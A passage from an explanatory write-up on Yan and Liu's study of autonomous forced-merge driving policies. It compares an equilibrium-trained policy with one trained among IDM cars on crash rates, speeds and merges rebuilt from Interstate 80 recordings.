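| IDM | 0 | 0 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 | 15.6 |

Yan and Liu include the constant-speed cars to represent distracted or uncooperative drivers. Against these cars, the two policies crashed at nearly the same rate, about 3%, so equilibrium training gave no measurable protection in the case that matters most for forced merges. The theory does not guarantee any, because an equilibrium policy is a best response to other drivers who also respond well, and a driver who never brakes does not. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable, because a car that never slows down will eventually hit any slower car that merges ahead of it. Both policies averaged only about 2 m/s in these tests, so neither was rushing into gaps.

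The policy trained among IDM cars drove much faster in IDM traffic than the equilibrium policy, averaging 9.7 m/s compared with 5.7 m/s, although it accelerated and braked about five times as hard. It had no collisions among the equilibrium drivers, so in this study fitting IDM did not by itself lead to crashes with other responsive drivers.

The equilibrium policy did better in 100 merges rebuilt from recordings of Interstate 80. It had no collisions, while the policy trained among IDM cars averaged 3.6. Like the cars in the constant-speed test, recorded cars do not normally react to the ego vehicle. But every recording contained a usable gap, because the ego vehicle started in the place of a human driver who had gone on to merge successfully. In some cases, the gap was there because another driver had made room.
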